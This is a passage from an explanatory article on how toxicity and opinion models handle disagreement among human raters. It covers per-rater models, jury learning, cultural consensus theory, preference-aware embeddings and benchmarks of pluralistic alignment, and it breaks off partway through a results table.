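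The researchers also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 571 posts. For prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was of borderline significance, and it may not mean that the classifier reflects the first group's views. If the second group rated nearly all these posts as very racist, their ratings would vary little, which alone would lower the correlation.

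These results complicate the case for protecting minority opinions. Raters who disagree with the majority label may be targets of the abuse or people who see nothing wrong with it, and a method that keeps every rater's answer preserves the opinions of both groups.

### What a majority label loses

Developers usually collect a few labels per comment and keep the most common one. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that this silences minorities and typically leaves a Western, white, male perspective. How true this is depends on who the raters are. The GoEmotions raters were reportedly all from India, so their majority vote would reflect different biases.

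Majority labels can also contradict each other, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out. Suppose 40% of a pool of raters consider a certain insult hateful, and three randomly chosen raters label each comment. The majority label will be "hateful" 35% of the time. If the insult appears in two comments labeled by different raters, the comments will get opposite majority labels 46% of the time, even though every rater is consistent.

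Training on the distribution of ratings avoids taking a majority vote, but each comment still has few raters. With three raters, the share who object can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so no single comment will show the true 40%. These errors tend to cancel out over many similar comments, so a model can still learn that about 40% of raters object. But as with the ratings of the dish, the shares don't show whether the same people object each time.

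### One output per rater

The multi-rater model in *Dealing with Disagreements* predicts each person's label separately. A shared text model turns comment $x$ into an embedding $\mathbf{h}(x)$, and each rater $j$ has a small output layer that turns the embedding into probabilities for the possible labels:

$$p_j(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_j\,\mathbf{h}(x) + \mathbf{b}_j\bigr)$$

Here $W_j$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$ are weights that belong to rater $j$, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training reduces the loss

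$$-\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \log p_j(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

where $A_i$ is the set of people who labelled comment $i$ and $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave it. People who did not label a comment add nothing to its loss, so the data can have gaps. Every label helps to train the shared text model, but only rater $j$'s labels train $W_j$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$.

Training on each rater's answer partly overcomes the shortage of raters. If only three people labelled a comment, the model can still predict what a fourth would have answered, based on that person's labels for other comments. This works poorly for people who labelled very little, because the model has to learn a separate set of weights from each rater's labels. With an embedding of 768 numbers and two possible labels, each rater adds 1,538 weights. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Majority Voting* that some GoEmotions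 raters labelled as few as 3 comments and others up to 4,800.

The model also can't distinguish an unusual opinion from a consistent mistake, so if a rater swapped the labels by accident, that rater's output layer would swap them too.

### Embeddings for people

A rater embedding needs fewer numbers per person. Instead of a full output layer, each rater gets a short list of numbers $\mathbf{e}_j$, and one function $\phi$, shared by all raters, combines it with the comment's embedding. Xu and Jurgens write the prediction as

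$$p(y_{ij} \mid \mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{e}_j) = \text{softmax}\bigl(\phi(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\bigr)$$

Training adjusts the rater embeddings along with everything else, so people who label comments in similar ways tend to end up close together.

In an invented example, a comment's embedding $\mathbf{h}$ has two numbers, one for swearing and one for attacks on a group, although the numbers in a real model have no such labels. A rater with embedding $\mathbf{e}$ has a $\sigma(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{e} - 1)$ chance of calling the comment toxic. Ann's embedding is (2, 1) and Ben's is (0, 3). A comment that swears but attacks nobody has the embedding (1, 0), so Ann has a 73% chance of calling it toxic and Ben has a 27% chance. A polite attack on a group has the embedding (0, 1), and the chances are 50% for Ann and 88% for Ben. The model can represent the pattern that Sap and colleagues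 found, in which one person is stricter about swearing and another about prejudice.

Someone who has never labelled anything has no embedding, so developers can try using demographic data instead. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) compares three ways to do so. The simplest is a list of ones and zeros that marks which categories a person belongs to. The second runs the person's attributes through the same language model that embeds the comments. The third starts from the ones and zeros and learns a more useful representation from them, with a loss designed to bring out patterns in how people label. All three attach the result to the end of the comment's embedding, so a comment embedding of (3, 1) and a person's list of (0, 1, 1) become (3, 1, 0, 1, 1).

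A rater's group may affect their answers for only some comments. For example, a woman might react differently from a man to a joke about women but not to one about football fans. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) therefore models the relationship between the rater's group and the group that a comment targets, and reports better toxicity predictions than models that leave this relationship out.

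### Choosing a jury

A moderation system that predicts hundreds of different answers still has to reach one decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the system's operator choose whose answers count by setting how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system then fills the seats with matching raters from its dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries and takes the median of the averages, so that one unusual jury has little effect on the outcome.

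Suppose a comment contains a joke about wheelchair users. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very toxic), the model predicts an average rating of 4.5 from wheelchair users and 2 from everyone else. The site removes comments that score 3 or more. The table shows the typical score from a jury of 12.

| Seats for wheelchair users | Seats for others | Jury's average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.2 | Keep |
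| 4 | 8 | 2.8 | Keep |
| 5 | 7 | 3.0 | Remove |
| 6 | 6 | 3.25 | Remove |

Giving wheelchair users a fifth seat changes the verdict, although nobody's predicted opinion has changed. The verdict also depends on how the jury combines its answers. If each juror instead voted to keep or remove the comment, and all the wheelchair users voted to remove it while everyone else voted to keep it, wheelchair users would need seven seats rather than five to get it removed.

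An operator could abuse this power by packing the jury with people who agree with the operator. But a developer who trains on majority labels has also chosen a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, and usually doesn't say so. If the operator states who is on the jury, users can at least see and dispute the choice. Predictions for a small group may still be unreliable. If the dataset includes only four wheelchair users, every prediction of how wheelchair users would judge the joke depends on those four people.

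Predicted answers also allow rules other than a majority vote. Let $p$ be the share of users who would find a comment hateful. Suppose that keeping it costs each of them $b$, and that removing it costs each of the other users $a$. Removal does less harm overall when $pb > (1-p)a$, which means

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, as in a majority vote. If hateful comments do three times as much harm to those they offend as removing them does to everyone else, the threshold falls to 25%. A classifier trained on majority labels doesn't estimate $p$ directly, so it can't reliably separate a comment that 30% of people find hateful from one that 5% do.

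Dataset makers sometimes build such a rule into their labels. Belay and colleagues describe a collection of African hate-speech data in which some languages had four raters per post. When the raters split two to two, the label "hate" took priority.

### Grouping anonymous raters

Many datasets identify raters only by a number, so nobody can assign jury seats by age or gender. Belay and colleagues group such raters by how they label. For each pair of raters, they calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, on the posts both labelled. They subtract it from 1 to get a distance, then use a standard clustering method to sort the raters into a few groups, usually three. The model learns each group's majority label for each post, with one output per group instead of one per rater.

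They tested this approach on 40 datasets in 18 languages. In many, the same three to five people labelled every post, so each person counted as a group. Fifteen datasets had enough raters for clustering, and the table shows their average macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights rare and common labels equally.

| Task | Datasets | Trained on majority vote | One output per rater | One output per group |
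|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 62.2 |
| Emotion | 5 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate speech | 6 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

Clustering helped a great deal with sentiment, but for hate speech nearly all of the improvement came from having separate outputs at all.

Some of the gains probably reflect failed training of the majority-vote models. On the English hate-speech data, the majority-vote model scored 47.4, almost exactly what a classifier would get by never flagging anything. On isiZulu it scored 21.0, also close to what a classifier would get by giving every post the same label. Across all 13 hate-speech datasets, separate outputs raised the average from 61.2 to 73.9. Without English and isiZulu, they raised it from 66.1 to 72.5.

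The researchers also scored every method by how well it predicted the majority's label, combining the groups' predictions with another majority vote. The results therefore show that minority answers can help a model predict the majority's, but they don't show how well it predicts the minority's.

### How much demographic data predict

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use demographic data at all. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues as evidence that such data may add little to predictions of individual labels. They also warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

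Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the conflicting findings. They split a person's judgement of a comment into three parts:

$$y = c + \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is how people in general see the comment, $\delta$ is how the person's demographic profile shifts that view, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else about the person. Across three datasets, no single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same comment. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

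When a model predicts one person's answer, $\varepsilon$ hides any improvement in $\delta$. Averaging over $n$ people divides the variance of $\varepsilon$ by $n$. If a comment splits people evenly, that variance is about 0.25 for one person and 0.003 for the average of 81 people, the typical number of ratings per item in one of the datasets. A small improvement in $\delta$ can then be detected.

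The results fit this account. Wang and colleagues gave language models a comment with or without the rater's demographic profile. Adding the profile and an instruction to reason about it barely changed accuracy on individual labels, from 58.7% to 58.8%. But it raised accuracy on whether most raters found the comment offensive from 67.3% to 69.0%, and reduced the squared error in the estimated share of offended raters from 0.191 to 0.128.

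Squared error may also have fallen partly because the models' answers varied more between raters. A model that sees only the comment tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater. If 40% of people are offended and the model answers "no" for everyone, its estimate is 0% and its squared error is 0.16. A model that varies its answers can get much closer to 40%, even if it is often wrong about which people are offended. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the researchers also asked the models to state the general view directly as a number, and those estimates improved too.

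Other information about a person often predicts their answers better than demographics do. Evidence comes from the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a contest for systems that predict how people's answers differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 15 teams' results. The previous edition included hate speech and misogyny, but this one used data on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the distribution of answers, each rater's own answer, or both.

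The winning team gave a language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic data made almost no difference. But another team, which fine-tuned a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped, perhaps because its model had less information to use.

The top three teams predicted individual answers first and then combined them into a distribution. The second-placed team did this with ten examples per rater (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). So a developer who needs only the overall split may still benefit from modelling individual raters.

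Individual raters' answers were still hard to predict when there were many raters. The irony data had 506 raters, and the winning system predicted 28.9% of their answers wrong. Always predicting the most common answer was wrong 31.6% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. The paraphrase data had only four raters, who also wrote explanations of their answers. The best system's average error on this data was 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for always predicting the most common answer.

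Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. Most users of a website have never labelled anything for it, so a moderation system would have to guess their views from demographics, a few questions or a description of their values.

### Estimating a group's view from a few people

A platform may not need to predict individuals at all. To find out whether older users find its comments offensive, it needs a reliable average for that group. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimate such averages by having a language model rate everything and then asking a small number of people to correct it. In its simplest form, the estimate for group $g$ is

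$$\hat{\theta}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\left[\hat{H}_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(H_i - \hat{H}_i)\right]$$

The sum runs over the group's $n_g$ text-rater pairs. For pair $i$, $\hat{H}_i$ is the model's rating and $H_i$ is the person's. The indicator $\xi_i$ is 1 if the researchers collected the person's rating and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that they would collect it. If the model's average for older raters is 1.4, and the older people in a simple random sample rate the same texts 0.5 points higher than the model does, the estimate is 1.9.

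The researchers first collect some human ratings at random. They then predict which demographic groups' ratings the model gets most wrong, and collect more ratings from those groups. Dividing by $\pi_i$ prevents the extra ratings from distorting the result. The table shows how well this worked for GPT-5.2's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. The second column gives the share of confidence intervals that contained the group's true average, which should be at least 90%. The errors are in percentage points.

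| Method | Intervals that were right | Average error, all ages | Error, aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.7% | Over 19 | Over 24 |
| Model imitating each group | 13.3% | Over 19 | 28.4 |
| Model with a few examples | 53.3% | 14.2 | Over 24 |
| Model plus randomly chosen people | 95.0% | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Model plus people from poorly predicted groups | 95.0% | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Human ratings made a large difference, but how the researchers chose the raters mattered much less. Focusing on poorly predicted groups slightly reduced the error for people aged 50 and over but raised the average error across all ages. A platform that cares equally about every age group could simply choose raters at random.

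Raters within these groups still differ. Raters under 30 gave the highest offensiveness rating to a comment insulting women's studies. Most raters aged 50 and over gave it the lowest, but one in their early fifties gave it the highest.

### Fine-tuning language models on disputed ratings

The methods above predict people's answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead studied how disagreement in the training data affects what a language model writes. They report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than using only the majority's rating.

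They had a language model without safety training answer prompts about gender, sometimes from an assigned point of view, such as that of someone who believes in patriarchy. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people rated 1,761 of these answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Each answer had about three raters, who disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

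The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune seven open models with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, but it changes the language model directly, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

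They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how much each version changed the models' toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle column gives the estimated number of ratings left in each version, based on the size of the dataset.

| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
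| Take the majority's rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

The 53% is the increase from 0.158 to 0.242. But averaging, which also removes disagreement, did almost as well as keeping every rating, with no clear difference between the two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model has to be trained on the disagreement. Training on the unanimous ratings may have worked badly mainly because there were so few of them.

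The majority vote was also unusually weak. With two raters, any disagreement is a tie. If three raters' answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, all three differ 48% of the time. The researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority" rating was often just one person's, which would explain why it did little better than picking one rater. An average uses everyone's answer even when no two people agree. A fairer test would collect perhaps 15 ratings per answer, so that the majority reflects more than one person's rating, and give each method the same number of training examples.

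Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from different groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings wrote responses that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. In the Reddit data that Mehrotra and colleagues used, men instead rated comments as more offensive than women did (1.77 against 1.58 out of 5). Agreement within each group was modest, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a model trained on women's ratings still blends many different views.

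The experiment varied whose ratings trained the models, but all of these toxicity scores came from one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, applying a single standard. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), GPT-4o-mini's instructions defined toxic language as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks, especially on cultural, racial or gender groups. Two human experts checked 50 responses, and their judgements matched GPT-4o-mini's 85% of the time.

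This matters most for the comparisons between groups. Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, but GPT-4o-mini gave lower emotional awareness scores to the models trained on Black participants' ratings. Those models' responses may be less emotionally aware, or they may show emotional awareness in ways that Black participants recognise and GPT-4o-mini doesn't. The researchers could find out by showing each model's responses to new raters from every group and reporting each group's ratings separately.

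## Finding groups that agree among themselves

Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from women, from men and from other demographic groups, but people within each group still disagreed a good deal. Researchers can instead group people who answer alike. Belay and colleagues did this with toxicity raters, and anthropologists have studied shared beliefs in a similar way since the 1980s. Researchers can use such groups to find out whether a population has one common view or several conflicting ones, and how many of those views a model represents.

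### Opinion surveys with ready-made groups

The first large studies of whose opinions models reflect used groups that the researchers had chosen in advance. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of people who chose that answer, both in the whole population and in 60 demographic groups. Their measure of alignment between two sets of answers, $D_1$ and $D_2$, was

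$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions and $N$ is the number of answers to a question. $\mathcal{WD}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

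All 60 groups resembled the US population more closely than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained only on internet text came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback moved towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single answer a probability above 99%. It often chose the most common answer among liberals, but it matched even liberals poorly because they disagree with one another. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but the model still matched some groups better than others.

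*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used countries as the groups. The researchers asked one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys and compared its answers with each country's, measuring similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores the order of the answers, so "agree" is as far from "agree strongly" as "disagree strongly" is. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, although only about 31% of Russians surveyed had chosen that answer.

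The models in both studies are long out of date, but using newer ones would not remove a limitation of the method. It compares answers one question at a time, and, as with the ratings of the dish, the share of people who give each answer doesn't show whether the same people agree each time. A country that splits evenly on ten questions may have two opposed camps or none. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that their country averages hide considerable variation. To find any camps, researchers have to look at which people give the same answers across many questions.

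### One answer key or two

Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed a method for this in 1986, called cultural consensus theory. It suits a researcher who wants to know, for example, which illnesses people in a village consider contagious, but doesn't know which villagers are well informed. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) compares the problem to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. If the villagers share one set of answers, those who agree most with everyone else probably know it best.

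The method starts with a table of how strongly each pair of people agrees across all the questions. Suppose Mia, Noor, Otto and Pia answer a questionnaire, and each person's agreement with themselves is 1. In table $A$, every pair agrees at 0.8. In table $B$, Mia and Noor agree at 0.8, as do Otto and Pia, but every other pair agrees at only 0.1.

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

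Each eigenvalue of such a table measures how much of the agreement follows a particular pattern. A pattern is a set of numbers, one for each person. Each person's new number is the sum of everyone's numbers, each multiplied by how much that person agrees with its owner. If every new number is the old one multiplied by the same factor, that factor is an eigenvalue.

Giving everyone the number 1 represents a view that all four share. In table $A$, each person's new number is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.4, so the eigenvalue is 3.4. A pattern that sets Mia (1) against Noor (−1) and leaves the others at 0 gives Mia 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and Noor −0.2, so its eigenvalue is 0.2. The largest eigenvalue is 17 times the next one, which indicates a single consensus.

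In table $B$, the shared pattern gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0. Setting Mia and Noor (1 each) against Otto and Pia (−1 each) gives 1 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6. The division between the pairs is almost as strong as the pattern all four share, which indicates two sets of answers.

A small gap between the two largest eigenvalues doesn't always mean that there are two groups. If every pair of the four people agreed at only 0.1, there would be four separate opinions and no groups. The eigenvalues would be 1.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the ratio of the first two would again be low. But the third would be as large as the second, while in table $B$ the third is only 0.2.

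Once researchers have confirmed that there is one consensus, they use the pattern for the largest eigenvalue to measure each person's "cultural competence", then average the answers, giving more weight to people who score higher. If they skip the check, the result can be meaningless. In table $B$, all four people receive equal weight, so if Mia and Noor answer 1 and Otto and Pia answer 5, the "consensus" is 3. "Competence" is also a misleading word for matters of taste, because the score measures only agreement with others.

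### A separate direction for each group

Cultural consensus theory in its original form treats every question separately, so it can't predict what a group thinks of something that nobody has rated. Gürkan and Suchow connected it to embeddings to overcome this. In their model, the view that group $v$ takes of item $k$ is

$$T_{vk} = \boldsymbol{\phi}_k \cdot \boldsymbol{\omega}_v$$

where $\boldsymbol{\phi}_k$ is the item's embedding and $\boldsymbol{\omega}_v$ is a list of weights for the group. This is an attribute direction, like the one that orders foods by sweetness, except that every group has its own. One group's direction for "healthy" might favour foods that are low in fat, and another's might favour foods that are low in sugar.

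A person's rating, after a transformation that stretches the rating scale, is then

$$X_{ik} = a_i\,(T_{vk} + \varepsilon_{ik}) + b_i$$

Here $a_i$ allows for people who use the ends of the scale more than others, $b_i$ allows for people who rate everything high or low, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is an error that tends to be smaller for competent people and easy items. These terms separate a habit of giving high ratings from a difference of opinion.

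The model's full name is the "infinite deep latent construct" model. "Infinite" refers to the number of groups, which the researchers don't fix in advance. Their starting assumption about group sizes works like breaking a stick. The first group's share of the population is a random part of the stick, the second group's share is a random part of what remains, and so on. There is always room for another group, but later groups tend to be small. In practice, the researchers cap the number of groups to keep the calculation manageable.

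They tested the model on 40 datasets of ratings, covering jokes, leaders, risks, healthy foods and first impressions of faces. They trained it on about 80% of the items and predicted ratings for the rest. On average, it explained 41% of the variation in ratings, compared with 33% for a version that allowed only one group. It found about five groups per dataset, and a single group was never the best fit. In 23 datasets, one group contained at least half of the people. The table shows some of the results.

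| Judgement | Variation explained with one group | With several groups | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| How funny a joke is | 27% | 27% | 12 |
| How attractive a face is | 41% | 45% | 6 |
| How trustworthy a face looks | 29% | 34% | 8 |
| How healthy a food is (non-experts) | 52% | 56% | 2 |
| How effective a leader is | 31% | 35% | 7 |
| How long a person's hair looks | 26% | 55% | 7 |

The largest improvement in the table is for hair length, which is not a matter of opinion in the way attractiveness is. People may have understood the question differently, or some may have read the scale backwards, as some of Warriner and colleagues' raters probably did. So a "culture" the model finds may be a group of people who misunderstood the task. For jokes, where tastes clearly differ, the model sorted people into 12 groups but predicted their ratings no better than it did with one group.

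The researchers also found that age, gender and similar characteristics did not clearly explain who belonged to which leadership group. A survey that reported only demographic averages could have missed these groups.

### Language models as members of a culture

In *Carefully Considering Culture* (August 2026), Pothugunta and Lalor used cultural consensus theory to compare ten language models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, with people on questions from the World Values Survey. They chose five "single-culture" countries, which have little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), and five "multi-culture" countries, which have more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Each model answered for each country with six different prompts.

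For each topic, they calculated how often the models' consensus answer matched the people's. They also compared the strength of the two consensuses, measured as the largest eigenvalue's share of the total. In the example of Mia and her friends, that share is 3.4/4 = 85% for table $A$ and 2.0/4 = 50% for table $B$. In the table below, a positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

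| Topic | Matching answers, single-culture | Matching answers, multi-culture | Difference in strength, single-culture | Difference in strength, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.150 | +0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the people's consensus answer, but their answers varied less than people's did. On science, the models agreed with one another on answers that often differed from the people's. Part of this contrast arises because the corruption questions had four possible answers and the science questions had ten, which made an exact match on science harder.

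The prompts probably explain some of the missing variety too. Most were questions about how someone from the country would answer, which encourages a typical response, whereas survey respondents answered for themselves. Giving the models descriptions of many different citizens would make the comparison fairer.

After correcting for the number of topics tested, the study found that single-culture and multi-culture countries differed significantly only in the strength of consensus on happiness and well-being. Those questions were about whether a family had recently gone without food, medicine or income. The answers depend on wealth, and most of the single-culture countries in the study are rich, so the difference may have little to do with culture. The study also sorted countries by ethnicity and did not look for like-minded groups within each country. A strong consensus among the models could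 therefore match the views of one group in a divided country, or an average of two groups' views.

### Why embeddings put opposed opinions close together

Survey questions have fixed answers, but people often express opinions in their own words. On deliberation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, they write short statements and vote on each other's. If people with similar views had similar embeddings, a platform could group them by their writing and estimate how they would vote on statements they haven't seen.

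*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to finding groups that agree. One of its examples is a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion but keeps almost all the words. A standard model gave the reversed statement a similarity score of 0.87 with the original, and gave a statement of the same opinion in different words only 0.82. Developers train such models mainly for tasks like search, where two texts on the same subject should be close together whichever side they take.

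Blair and colleagues explain the problem by splitting an embedding into one part that reflects the writer's views and another that reflects wording and style. Let $a$ be a person's own statement, $p$ a statement they prefer and $n$ one they like less. The difference in similarity is then

$$s(a,p) - s(a,n) = \Delta_{\text{views}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}}$$

Ordinary cosine similarity adds the wording and opinion parts without distinguishing between them. This often works, because people who share a view tend to use the same words. It fails when the two conflict and the difference in wording is larger.

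The researchers trained on such cases. They had one language model write opinions on political and social issues and another rewrite each opinion twice, once with the same view in different words and once with the opposite view in nearly the same words. They then used these triplets and the Bradley–Terry loss to train the embedding model to place each original closer to the rewrite that shared its view. Because wording is misleading in every triplet, training reduces its influence. For the best model, 750 triplets were enough.

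They tested the result on 11 datasets, covering subjects such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage, by checking whether a person's own text was closer to a statement that person preferred than to one they liked less. Guessing would score 50%. They also made 875 "hard" triplets by rewriting participants' statements as they had in training.

| Embedding model | Real preferences, before | Real preferences, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
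|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

On the hard triplets, BGE-large chose the statement with the opposite view 94% of the time before training, which confirms the diagnosis. The gains on real preferences are much smaller. With sentence-T5-XL, accuracy rose on eight datasets and fell on three. The largest rise, 12 points on Brexit, and the largest fall, 7 points on universal basic income, both come from test sets of only four or five people. When every participant counts equally, the average gain is 2.0 points. Training improved the predictions for 52% of participants and made them worse for 31%.

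Training on ordinary triplets, in which statements with the same view also share wording, raised accuracy on real preferences to 67.0%, so about half of the improvement doesn't depend on separating views from wording. But accuracy on the hard triplets reached only 59.3% with this training.

Votes on the topic itself help more. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes and ratings to find the 20 directions in its embeddings that best predicted preferences on each topic, which raised accuracy to 77.6%. About 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough to match the model trained on rewritten opinions, so a platform that already collects votes has little reason to rely on text alone.

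Retraining the embeddings has so far helped modestly with finding groups. The researchers clustered Remesh users by the embeddings of their comments and checked how often people approved of comments from their own cluster and from others. Approval was 5.6 percentage points higher within clusters with the original embeddings and 6.7 points higher with the retrained ones.

### Three kinds of pluralism

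After finding groups, we still have to decide what a model should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning it can represent several legitimate points of view.

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not enough to settle the matter, or if a large part of the population would agree with it.
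- A steerable model gives the answer that fits a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

For the dish that six of ten people found delicious and four found awful, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain that many people love it and others can't stand it, perhaps with the reasons. A steerable model would answer "awful" for a user who shares the tastes of the four. A distributional model would answer "delicious" 60% of the time and "awful" 40%. That is useful for simulating a survey, but a person deciding what to order would get an answer that depends on chance.

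All three have drawbacks. If a model lists every reasonable answer, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and the list can give a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Steering can produce stereotypes, as it did when Durmus and colleagues asked for a Russian answer. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and its developer has to choose which population it should match. Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that standard training on human preferences makes models less distributional, which fits the near-certain answers of text-davinci-003.

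### How many viewpoints an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the first of these ideas into a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people representative of the United States in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The test has 60 questions, 15 on political issues such as gun control and 45 on personal values such as whether soulmates are real.

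Each participant wrote a short answer to three questions, then voted on at least ten answers by other people. They also read answers from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group as represented if its members gave the model's answer an average of at least 4. A model's coverage of question $x$ is

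$$\text{coverage}(x) = \frac{\text{number of groups represented}}{\text{number of groups found}}$$

and its score is the average over all the questions. A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six groups, the largest of which wanted stricter laws and contained about 61% of participants. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of the six, for a coverage of 0.33, or 0.66 when weighted by size. The other seven models represented none. The table gives the overall scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

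| Model | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
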